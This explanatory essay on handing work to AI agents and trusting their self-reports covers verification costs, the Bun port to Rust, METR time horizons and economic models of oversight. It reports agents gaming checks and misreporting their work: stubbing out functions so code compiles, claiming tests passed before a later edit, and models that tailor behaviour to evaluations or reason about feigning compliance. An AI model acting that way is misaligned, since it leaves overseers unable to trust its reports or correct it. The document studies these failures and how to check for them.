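# Delegating work to AI agents and depending on their own reports

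## Handing work to AI agents and relying on their reports

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, programs and web pages, with little human direction. Organisations use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. When an agent finishes, it usually leaves a short written report of what it did, and the person who set the task often has little else to judge the work by. One worry is that relying on these reports may stop being a choice, because markets and incentives can push reliance to the point where humans can no longer verify the work or the monitoring of the work.

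Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that turns the model's output into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the agent plans a next step, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. The study calls the software that runs this loop the harness. The harness matters for verification because it can log each step as it happens, regardless of what the model later writes about it.

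### An overnight change to a program

Suppose a programmer at a small online shop learns that the checkout page sometimes applies a discount twice. In the evening she gives an agent access to the shop's code and asks it to fix the bug. Overnight the agent opens files, edits some, runs the shop's tests and edits again. In the morning she finds the changed code and a summary in which the agent reports that it found the cause and fixed it, and that all tests pass.

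The programmer is the overseer, the person or body responsible for an agent's work and entitled to stop or correct it. The summary is a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did, found or achieved. The harness has also kept an action record, a log of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results that came back. The self-report and the action record can differ even when nothing dramatic has happened. For example, the record might show that the agent ran the tests at ten past three, saw them pass, and edited one more file five minutes later, so the claim about the tests was true of an earlier version of the program.

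Verification means finding out whether work was done properly without relying on the word of whoever did it. The programmer could verify part of the work with a two-minute trial purchase using a discount code, but she would verify nothing by studying the summary for an hour. How much she can verify depends on her oversight capacity, which is the time, skill, access and authority to check the work and act on what she finds. She may lack any one of these. She may have only ten minutes before a meeting, she may never have learned how the payment code works, or the log may be in a system she cannot open. Or her manager may already have promised customers the fix, in which case she can find a fault and still be unable to delay the release.

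In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a task also assigns authority and responsibility, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. They list properties of a task that should govern how it is delegated, and two of them bear directly on the checkout page. Verifiability is the relative difficulty and cost of validating the outcome, and reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. The programmer can restore yesterday's code in seconds, but she cannot unsend an email that the agent sent to every customer who paid the wrong price.

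### Three grounds for accepting the work

The programmer can accept the change on three grounds. She can inspect the altered code and work out for herself whether it does the job. She can consult evidence that the agent did not write, such as tests a colleague wrote last year, the action record, or the next day's receipts. Or she can trust the agent's summary.

Inspection takes longer the more work there is. Outside evidence can be much quicker to use, provided that it already exists and covers the part of the work where the fault lies. Last year's tests, for example, may never have covered two discounts applied at once. Trusting the agent requires no checking at the time, and it can be reasonable if the agent has done well on fifty similar tasks. But someone must have checked those tasks, by inspection or against outside evidence, because accepting the agent's summaries doesn't show that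 the work was good.

Some evidence that looks independent actually depends on the agent. If an agent writes new tests and they pass, the result is real, but the agent chose what to test. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this substitution, in which the system that acted also generates the explanation and validation that justify its action. They pair it with compression, in which a concise result stands in for many steps and can hide the decisive one. They argue more broadly that when people stop watching each step, verification moves into the surrounding permissions, logs, stopping points and checks.

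Public documents describe the controls on agents unevenly. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Logs or other traces of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, and stopping points in 6. Only 4 made clear whether the evaluator was independent of whatever did the work, and only 2 showed how to recover from a wrong action. The audit covers only what developers and researchers publish, so undisclosed controls may well exist. But Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents rich in operating detail, and a random sample would probably have described fewer controls.

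### Half a million lines in eleven days

The programmer in the checkout example could inspect everything if she wanted to, but a project from May 2026 was too large for that. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in a language called Zig and had recurrent memory faults that another language, Rust, largely prevents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), recounts how he had agents translate the whole program in 11 days. He supervised up to about 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. He puts the computing bill at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

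No single person could have read the result in that time. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 535,000 lines takes about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 forty-hour weeks, and eleven days contain only 264 hours. The change that Sumner finally merged was larger than the original, at just over a million added lines, and would take about 2,500 hours to read. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so an hour of their output would take about 195 hours to read.

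So Sumner relied mostly on other things, above all a test suite that the team already used for the Zig version. Because the suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, it could run against the Rust version unchanged. Sumner required the whole suite to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor; on one of these, it made 1.39 million checks across about 60,000 tests. He also confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any. The Rust compiler was a further check, because it rejects programs containing certain kinds of memory error. At one stage it listed about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through.

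Other agents then reviewed the code. For each piece, two further instances of Claude received the changes without the writer's reasoning, along with an instruction to assume that the code was wrong. They caught real faults, including one where the code gave a library a block of memory that the library would need a moment later, then released the block immediately. The compiler had accepted this code, and it looked plausible. Sumner read a good deal of the code with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he focused much of his attention on the process. He watched what the agents produced, checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies, and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

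When the agents were told to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. An agent could then have truthfully reported that the code compiled, even though the work was not done. Sumner noticed this, along with suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds, and added a rule that reviewers must reject such code.

Of the three grounds, Sumner relied mainly on outside evidence in accepting the port, with some support from partial inspection and little from summaries. The evidence was good but incomplete. He counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before and broke in the translation, all since repaired. One came from a line that reads almost identically in the two languages. In Zig, a step placed inside a certain kind of check always runs, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the version released to users. The developers'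 own test builds worked, and a person comparing the two texts would have seen a faithful translation. The new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one.

Readers of this story also depend on a report, Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. Outsiders can check a little of his account. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) tested Sumner's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already ran on the Rust version. He searched the Claude Code program file on his own computer and found the label of a Bun release, 1.4.0, that the public could not yet download as a finished version. This supports Sumner's claim about what Anthropic shipped, but it isn't evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the million lines.

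Bun was also an unusually favourable case. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and years of human work had gone into the tests. Reid and colleagues call software the exception among domains, since programs can check its outputs and errors surface quickly. Verifying legal work takes the judgement of a qualified practitioner, and a long-range plan may have no correct answer to check against.

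### How long a task agents can complete

How far an overseer can leave an agent alone depends partly on how long a task the agent can finish. The standard measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

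A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails as often as it succeeds, so an overseer who knows only that the agent has finished a task of that length knows very little about whether it succeeded. A failed attempt can end in a confident summary as easily as a successful one can, and controlled tests are needed to measure how often that happens.

The trend in time horizons deserves more weight than a horizon's exact length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23. Some doublings are also easier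 than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger reservation is that METR's horizons describe work that somebody has already made checkable, because METR needs to know whether a model succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people score their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Agents thus seem strongest at work that is easiest to check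 without relying on their own reports. That is reassuring only as long as people mainly delegate that kind of work.

### The claim in five links

The worry about losing the ability to verify is easier to assess as five linked claims, because evidence can support or undermine each one separately.

1. Delegation grows. People give agents more tasks, longer tasks and more authority. Usage data can show this, as can the share of code that AI writes at AI companies.
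2. Verification costs more relative to output. Producing a unit of work gets cheaper faster than checking it does. The link fails if better tests, proofs and review tools bring down the cost of checking at the same pace.
3. People check less, or hand the checking to AI. They might instead keep inspecting and accept slower output, or delegate only what they can check.
4. The ability to check declines. Overseers lose practice, newcomers never acquire the skill, or the work grows in ways that nobody on the staff understands.
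5. Going back becomes too costly. An organisation that discovers the problem can no longer afford to return to work that its people can verify.

The Bun port fits the early links better than the later ones. One engineer delegated work that would have taken a team a year, and complete human inspection was not feasible. Other instances of the same model, which may share the writer's blind spots, did most of the line-by-line review. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, and a ratio of 64 to one makes that question relevant here. Yet Sumner chose a literal translation partly so that his team could still maintain the program, and he reports that anyone who understood the old code understands the new. His experience also partly contradicts the fifth link. Choosing a programming language used to be close to irreversible for a project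 of Bun's size, and agents made it possible to switch, though only by relying on agents again.

Each of the five links can hold even when the agent does not intend to deceive anyone. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they note that models in controlled settings have tailored their behaviour to evaluations and reasoned about pretending to comply. Deliberate deception would make every link harder to break. But an agent that takes an instruction too literally, or runs its tests before making its last edit, can leave its overseer with the same false belief as a deceptive one, and an overseer who has stopped checking cannot tell the cases apart.

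## Theory: when it stops being worthwhile to check

If checking work becomes more expensive relative to producing it, people may check less. Whether they do depends on whether a check is worthwhile to the person who would make it. For one overseer and one piece of work, that depends on four quantities: the chance p that the work contains a fault, the chance d that a check finds the fault if there is one, the loss L if the fault goes through, and the cost c of the check.

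An overseer who skips the check expects to lose p × L. One who checks pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L, because some faults slip past. Comparing the two gives a simple rule: check if

p × d × L > c.

(If repairs are expensive, L is the loss minus the cost of the repair.)

Suppose the programmer at the online shop takes an hour to read the agent's changes, which costs the shop $60. She would spot half of all faults, and a fault would cost the shop $5,000. Since d × L is $2,500, checking is worthwhile only if p exceeds 60/2,500, or 2.4%. If she thinks one such change in 20 is faulty, checking saves $125 on average, so she should read the code. At one in 50, it saves only $50, less than the hour costs, so she should skip the check.

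Longer work raises the threshold. A job ten times as long takes about ten hours to read, so if d and L stay the same, c becomes $600 and the threshold 24%. Once c passes $2,500, or about 42 hours of reading, the check costs more than it saves even when a fault is certain. At the same hourly rate, reading the million lines that agents wrote for Sumner's Bun port would have cost $150,000. Longer jobs also have more places for faults and can do more damage, so p and L tend to rise along with c, and for a while the increases may cancel out. But p cannot exceed 100% and L cannot exceed what the business stands to lose, while reading time keeps growing with the length of the job. An overseer can avoid this problem by lowering c, as Sumner did with a ready-made test suite, or by reading only the riskiest part.

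A better agent can also lead to more faults getting through, because the programmer may stop reading its changes. Suppose 3% of changes are faulty. The programmer reads every one, because the hour it takes saves $75, and 15 faults per thousand changes get past her. If the rate falls to 2.3%, the hour saves only $57.50, which is less than it costs, so she stops reading and 23 faults per thousand get through. The shop is better off, because its average cost per change, including faults and reading, drops from $135 to $115. Its customers may be worse off if some of the loss falls on them and the shop leaves that part out of L.

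### What an overseer stops learning

The p in the rule is the overseer's own estimate, which she can update with each result while she checks. Once she stops, her estimate stays the same, but the real rate can change because the supplier replaces the model or the shop hands over harder work. Suppose the real rate rises from 2% to 10%. Each unread change now costs the shop $500 on average. Reading would reduce that to $310, including her time, but nothing prompts her to start again unless she learns of the faults some other way.

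Mistakes about p are therefore harder to correct when the overseer trusts the agent too much, because she stops checking and so loses the evidence that would have corrected her. If she trusts it too little, she keeps checking, finds few faults and corrects herself.

Justifying a belief that p is below 2.4% also takes a surprising amount of checking. If each check catches only half the faults, an agent with a fault rate of 11.6% would still produce fifty clean checks in a row one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 2.4% by the same standard, the programmer would need about 250 clean checks in a row, at a cost of $15,000.

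A far-sighted overseer would count this information as a benefit of checking. She would keep checking some of the work, perhaps at random, even after checking was no longer worthwhile for a single task on its own. How much of this extra checking she should do depends on how many more tasks she expects to delegate. Someone who decides afresh each time, with a deadline that afternoon, will not take the information into account.

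### Reports from people who know more

Whether faults show up without checking depends on the kind of work. Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give petrol as an ordinary good with well-known characteristics, clothes as a search good that people inspect before buying, and wine as an experience good that they can judge only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Repairs are the typical case: a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after they have paid the bill.

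The checkout fix is mostly an experience good, because tomorrow's receipts will show whether the discount still applies twice. A flaw that lets an intruder read customers' card numbers is closer to a credence good, at least until somebody exploits it. The programmer still learns about p if she stops checking discounts, though only after the fault has done some harm, but she may learn nothing for years if she stops checking for security flaws.

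Theoretical results differ on whether markets keep sellers of credence goods honest. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) find that when customers cannot assess a service before or after buying it, the market has no equilibrium without fraud. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) finds that honest equilibria exist when customers can infer sellers' incentives from prices and market shares, which give them evidence besides the seller's word and the work itself.

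In other settings, the less informed party can pay to learn the truth and must decide when to do so. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a firm that raises money from an outsider, where only the firm knows how its project turned out. If the contract must fix in advance which outcomes lead to an audit, the best one looks like an ordinary bond. When the project does well, the firm pays a fixed sum without an audit. When it does badly, the firm declares that it cannot pay that sum, undergoes an audit and pays less. The firm gains nothing by understating a good year, because the audit would expose it, and the outsider doesn't need to know how good the year was, because the payment is the same. The contract calls for fewer audits as they become more expensive. In one of Townsend's examples, it requires an audit for every outcome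 when audits are free and for none when an audit would consume the entire sum at stake.

Applying that pattern to AI agents would put the checks in the wrong place, because an agent's reports of success are the ones that need checking. A firm that reports a good year has to hand over money, which the outsider can count, whereas an agent that reports success hands over a piece of work and a claim that is just as easy to make when it is false. Townsend also assumes that verification always reveals the truth, which amounts to setting d at 100%.

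The overseer usually has a boss too, and how the boss measures her work affects how much she checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs in which some duties are easy to measure and others are not. Paying for the measurable duties draws attention away from the rest. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing. They also cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her classes answers to the state's tests to improve her performance rating. The harder the other duties are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable ones should be, and a flat wage can be the best arrangement.

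A company has the same problem if it counts the features its programmers release but cannot see how carefully they read an agent's code. Every hour a programmer spends checking is an hour she can't spend on features, so her private c includes the credit she loses by releasing less. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. For agents' work, that suggests a separate reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on output.

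An overseer with good reason to check can still have little control over what gets approved. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows too little to judge a proposal does best to approve it if the subordinate's aims are not too far from her own, because a choice made in ignorance would probably be worse. The subordinate then has the real authority. A superior with many subordinates has less time to learn about each one's work, and an urgent decision leaves less time to investigate. If a subordinate's aims are close enough to hers, she approves without looking. An engineer who supervises 64 agents at once has the right to reject anything they write, but he controls only the part he has time to understand.

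Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect a superior to overrule them. In their model, a firm therefore always does best by giving superiors more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because an overloaded superior can credibly promise not to interfere.

### A helpful AI and a less attentive person

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt that model by replacing the superior's own investigation with an AI. An employer must choose among projects whose worth nobody knows at first. An employee can find out through effort, while the AI finds out at no extra cost but only some of the time. The employer decides which of them has the final say. The employee makes less effort as the AI gets more reliable, because the effort is more often unnecessary.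 Effort generally falls further if the AI has the final say. Athey and colleagues compare this drop in effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

A numerical example using the simplest version of their model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the employer and the employee's favourite is worth 80. Without an AI, the employee always learns what the projects are worth and picks the favourite, so the employer gets 80. If the employer adds an AI that identifies the best project half the time and whose choice overrides the employee's, the employee puts in less effort and learns what the projects are worth only half the time. The employer then gets 100 in half of all cases, 80 in a quarter and nothing in a quarter, an average of 70. The AI has to identify the best project three times in four for the employer to get 80 again.

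An employer may therefore prefer a worse AI than the best available. Athey and colleagues describe an "unreliable AI", which performs below what is technically possible so that people stay alert. They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which leans towards choices the employee dislikes so that the employee works harder to pre-empt it. The employer always prefers a better AI if the employee's aims differ enough from the employer's, or if the AI's quality has little effect on how hard the employee works. An employer who could get a perfect AI would put it in charge.

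In the basic version of this model, the AI is never wrong: it either knows the answer or offers none. The employee puts effort into finding an answer independently, not into checking the AI's. Harm occurs when neither of them knows the answer. An agent that confidently reports a wrong result causes a further kind of harm, which this model does not cover.

### When the worker gains and the institution loses

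Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, allow for wrong results. A worker can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI and either accept the output or verify it. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She weighs her benefit from success and loss from failure against her effort. The institution has its own stakes, normally larger, and bears only part of the burden of her effort. It judges her by outcomes and sets a minimum standard for her "quality", which Huang and colleagues define as the value to the institution of whatever she chooses to do.

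Her reason to verify has the same form as the rule for one overseer. Here p is the AI's failure rate, d is her chance of detecting an error, and c is the effort of verifying. L is her own stake in the outcome multiplied by her chance of succeeding when she redoes the task, minus the effort of redoing it, and does not include the institution's losses.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI that succeeds 65% of the time, a worker who succeeds 75% of the time, and a difference between success and failure that is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Their formulas give these values for a worker of middling speed:

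| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates and accepts the result | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and verifies, as a highly skilled checker | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The institution's minimum standard in this example is 6.4. A worker who is poor at finding errors will delegate and accept the result without checking it, because checking would take more effort than it is worth to her. She is better off, but the result falls below the institution's standard, even though she has made no mistake and has no bias towards machines.

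The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so she delegates everything or nothing, and a slight change in her abilities can switch her from careful manual work to accepting whatever the AI produces. AI raises her value to the institution only if her skill at verification exceeds a level that depends on how efficiently she works by hand. Below that level, her value stays the same if she keeps working by hand and falls if she delegates. As a result, some slow workers who verify well rise above the standard, while some fast workers who verify poorly drop below it.

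A better AI can leave the institution worse off. A faster worker who checks poorly prefers to work by hand when the AI's success rate is 65%, and is worth 7.2 to the institution. If the success rate rises to 70%, she prefers to delegate without checking, which is worth only 6.2. The online shop's programmer similarly stopped reading code when the fault rate fell from 3% to 2.3%. A modest gain in checking skill can also harm the institution if it makes delegation attractive before the worker checks well enough to make it safe.

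The results on quality depend on two assumptions. The institution must have more at stake in success than the worker does, after adjusting for the share of her costs that it bears. More skilled verifiers must also catch at least as many errors as less skilled ones, even if they choose to check less carefully. Both assumptions seem reasonable for most workplaces. The basic model is more restrictive, since the worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is and decides only once, so she cannot learn or lose skill. Huang and colleagues relax some of these restrictions. If the worker overrates the AI, the harm spreads to more types of worker. If delegation becomes steadily more burdensome the more she delegates, she switches gradually rather than abruptly, but the overall pattern remains.

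Their remedies follow from the gap between the two sets of stakes. An institution that can observe verification can pay for it directly. In the illustration, a small reward leads more workers to verify and shrinks the group whose quality falls. If training costs the same either way, teaching people to find errors usually raises quality more cheaply than teaching them to work faster.

None of this is a test on real workers, though Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician from a set of diagnostic data as an illustration. Working alone, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. The drop from 17 to 15 is in the direction the theory predicts, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

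### An agent with no interests of its own

Most of these models explain what people do by what they want. If an AI agent wants nothing, and its way of reporting is a habit left by training, we have to examine the models' premises to tell which results still hold, because evidence about agents doesn't yet address this directly.

The rule for one overseer is unaffected, because p is just the frequency of faults, whatever their cause. Huang and colleagues treat the AI as a fixed success rate, so their results also hold. In the model by Athey and colleagues, the human is the one who slackens. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument still applies to an overseer whose boss counts output, and a superior who lacks information still has to rubber-stamp.

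Aghion and Tirole's argument for overload, however, does not apply to an AI agent with no stake in its proposals. Human subordinates try harder when they expect their superior to leave their choices alone. Such an agent does not, so a firm that overloads its overseers gives up control without gaining any initiative.

The prospect of an audit also doesn't make an agent without interests more honest, as it does Townsend's firm, which would lose money by lying. But such an agent doesn't get worse when its overseer stops checking, which is an advantage over human staff, who may grow careless once they notice that nobody checks. A check can catch the fault at hand, but it can improve later reports only if the finding leads somebody to change the agent's instructions or training. If training has rewarded the appearance of success, every copy of the model is likely to share the habit, so replacing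 one copy with another won't help.

Checks could still have a distorted deterrent effect if an agent tailors its behaviour to evaluations, which Tomašev and colleagues note some models have done. Such an agent's work would have fewer faults where it detects a check than where it doesn't, whether or not the agent wants anything. Its record on checked work would give little reason to trust the rest.

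How far an agent's self-reports can be trusted also depends on how often it admits failure. Suppose that two agents each get 10% of their jobs wrong and never report a failure when the work is sound. The first admits 80% of its failures, so only 2.2% of the jobs it reports as successes are faulty. That is below the programmer's threshold of 2.4%, so she can accept those jobs unread. The second admits 50% of its failures, so 5.3% of its reported successes are faulty and she should read them all. The two agents' reports of success may look identical.

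## Theory: an economy that produces more than it can verify

An overseer who stops checking a fairly reliable agent may be making a sensible choice for her own firm. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) consider a whole economy in which firms face that choice while the cost of doing work falls faster than the cost of checking it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They argue that people's capacity to verify work, rather than agents' capacity to produce it, then limits what people gain from AI. They also argue that unverified work will accumulate while the number of people able to check it falls.

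### Two costs for every task

Catalini and colleagues give every task in the economy a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The first is

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge).

Difficulty is roughly the number of things someone would have to measure to get the task right. Knowledge includes both what is public and what a firm keeps to itself, such as its records of unusual cases. More computing power or knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate, and an agent takes over a task once automating it costs less than the human wage.

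The second formula is

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the truth about a result, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experience is in the denominator because an expert can often predict how something will turn out. A task counts as verifiable if verifying it costs less than the verification budget, the most a firm will pay for safety on that task.

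Suppose an expert earns $60 an hour and has an experience level of 5 on the model's scale, and it takes ten hours to find out whether a result is sound. Verification then costs $120, so the task is verifiable on a budget of $200. If the delay were twenty hours, verification would cost $240 and exceed the budget.

The rule for a single overseer counted only the time she spent reading as checking. Catalini and colleagues instead count the whole period during which an error could stay hidden, because someone is responsible for the outcome all that time. A venture capitalist may review an investment in an afternoon and then answer for it for seven years. By this measure, most long-range decisions take too long to verify, however short the review.

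### Seven tasks automated, four of them verified

Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether they are affordable to automate and whether they are affordable to verify. For example, in an economy with ten equally large tasks, agents might be able to do seven affordably and humans might be able to verify six affordably, with only four tasks in both groups.

| Zone | Affordable for agents to do | Affordable for humans to verify | Tasks |
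|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | 3 |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | 2 |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | 1 |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks agents can do affordably minus the share humans can verify affordably, or 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The verifiable share, which counts only tasks that meet both conditions, is 0.4. The share of tasks that agents can do affordably but humans cannot verify affordably is therefore 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is larger than the measurability gap.

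The gap equals the Runaway Risk share minus the Human Artisan share, so the two Human Artisan tasks bring it below 0.3. People can verify those tasks, but agents don't do them, so being able to verify them doesn't make any agent's work safer. The gap can also change while the Runaway Risk share stays the same. If people learned to verify the one Pure Tacit task, the gap would fall to zero, but agents could still do three tasks that people can't verify. If agents learned to do the two Human Artisan tasks, the gap would triple to 0.3, even though people could verify all the newly automated work.

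Catalini and colleagues recognise this. They write that the risk comes from tasks that agents can do but humans cannot affordably verify, and that the gap can even be negative. They still use the gap to gauge pressure because they expect it to rise with the quantity of these tasks when automation spreads faster than verification. Once agents can do everything affordably, no Human Artisan tasks remain and the two quantities are equal. Until then, a small gap is poor evidence of safety.

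The choice of measure also affects the model's results. Catalini and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which agents do what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their equation, the time people spend steering and verifying raises alignment, and a positive gap lowers it. When the gap is zero, nothing lowers alignment, so any steady amount of human effort eventually raises it to 1. In the version of the example with a gap of zero, the agents doing three unverified tasks would therefore end up perfectly aligned. Using 0.3 instead of the gap in the equation would avoid this odd result.

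Even the 0.3 figure only counts tasks. The three unverified tasks might be drafting internal memos or running a power grid, so a measure of risk would have to weight each one by the chance of a fault and the loss that fault would cause.

### How the supply of experts could run down

Experience is a fixed number in the cost formula, but Catalini and colleagues also model where it comes from. In the simpler of their two versions,

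yearly change in experience = routine work + practice − loss rate × experience.

Routine work here is the share of people's time spent on measurable tasks, which agents can therefore learn to do. Practice is time spent mainly on learning, such as a mock trial for law students. The last term is the experience that people lose each year if nothing renews it. Experience stops changing when gains equal losses, at a level of (routine work + practice) / loss rate.

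Suppose people lose 10% of their experience a year, spend half their time on routine work and do no separate practice. Their experience settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, the level at which verifying the earlier task cost $120. If agents then take over much of the routine work, so that people spend only a fifth of their time on it, experience falls towards 2. The cost of verifying the task rises towards $300, passing the $200 budget after about 11 years. If people also spent a tenth of their time on practice from the start, the cost would never pass $200.

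Catalini and colleagues call this decline the Missing Junior Loop. Beginners used to learn from routine work, partly by seeing which details a senior colleague ignored. A firm saves money by giving that work to agents, but the resulting shortage of experts appears years later, perhaps at another firm. In the fuller version of the equation, formal education is multiplied by hands-on work, so no amount of schooling makes up for a complete lack of practice. Simulations could replace some of the lost experience, but Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because agents can learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

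People gain no experience from verifying in either version, which seems too strict an assumption. A programmer who reviews agents' code and later hears which parts failed learns how such code fails, which is the knowledge a reviewer needs. She may learn less than she would by writing the code, but if she learns even half as much, the decline is much smaller.

The second process, the Codifier's Curse, affects people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects an agent's draft contract, the draft and the correction together make a training example, so her checking makes her own work cheaper to automate later. She might prefer that nobody recorded her corrections, but other lawyers know much the same things, and one of them will take the paid work if she refuses it. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each expert's sensible choice leaves experts as a group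 worse off.

Catalini and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the same records can also make verification cheaper. For example, a register of past failures can reveal in minutes a fault that would otherwise take months to surface. So the corrections could move a task either out of the Runaway Risk zone or into it. The core model doesn't show which effect is stronger, because it leaves out how experts' checking feeds back into automation.

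### Losses that fall on other people

A firm might knowingly use agents for work that it cannot afford to verify, because it keeps all the savings and bears only part of the loss when something goes wrong. The rest of the loss is an externality, because it falls on people who did not make the decision.

The online shop example shows the effect. Reading the agent's changes is worthwhile when more than 2.4% of them are faulty. If half of the $5,000 loss from each fault falls on customers, the shop counts only $2,500, so its threshold for reading doubles to 4.8%, even though neither the agent nor the programmer has changed.

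Between the two thresholds, skipping the reading benefits the shop but leaves the shop and its customers worse off overall. If 4% of changes are faulty, skipping it saves $60 of the programmer's time per change and loses the shop an average of $50 through extra faults. The shop comes out $10 ahead, so a well-run shop will skip the reading every time. Customers also lose an average of $50, so the combined loss is $40 per change.

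Catalini and colleagues add a second reason why firms check too little. A firm that verifies its agents' work also produces tools, precedents and knowledge of what goes wrong, which other firms can use for free. In their model, firms' verification effort falls to zero as the share of the harm they bear falls to zero. They therefore want liability and insurance rules that make firms bear more of the harm.

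They name the total harm the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks finished, passes automated tests and brings in revenue before its faults emerge. One of their examples is a tutoring program that pleases students by giving them answers, so that its ratings rise while the students learn less. The formula is

harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of agent labour.

The verifiable share in this formula must be a share of the work agents do, as Catalini and colleagues specify. In the ten-task economy, that is four tasks in seven, or 57%. Using the original 0.4 would count three tasks that agents don't do as unverified agent work and overstate the harm by 40%. The formula also counts all the damage from unverified work, including the half that the shop itself bears, so it measures more than an externality in the usual sense.

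A more serious problem is that the model counts only verified agent labour towards useful output, so the three tasks in the Runaway Risk zone contribute nothing, even if the agents do them perfectly. This is hard to accept, because the programmer is right to leave an agent's changes unread when 2% are faulty, and the other 98% still work. If unverified work has no value in a model, verification will limit the model's economy under almost any other assumptions.

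*Theory Slop*, a thinkingaides blog post written with AI assistance, points to this weakness in one of its objections. It argues that AI will not need human checkers if it becomes as capable as Catalini and colleagues expect. That goes too far, since a highly capable agent can still pursue the wrong goal, and somebody has to find out whether it does. But the objection holds wherever people have good evidence from earlier checks that an agent rarely fails.

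The post also argues that doctors, lawyers and engineers already sign for their work and would ruin themselves by passing on unverified output. This is consistent with the model, because a professional who could lose her licence has a large verification budget. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep hiring expert checkers where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Licensing offers less protection where no single person signs for the work, or where the harm is spread thinly over many people who may never trace its source.

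### Whether biology limits verification

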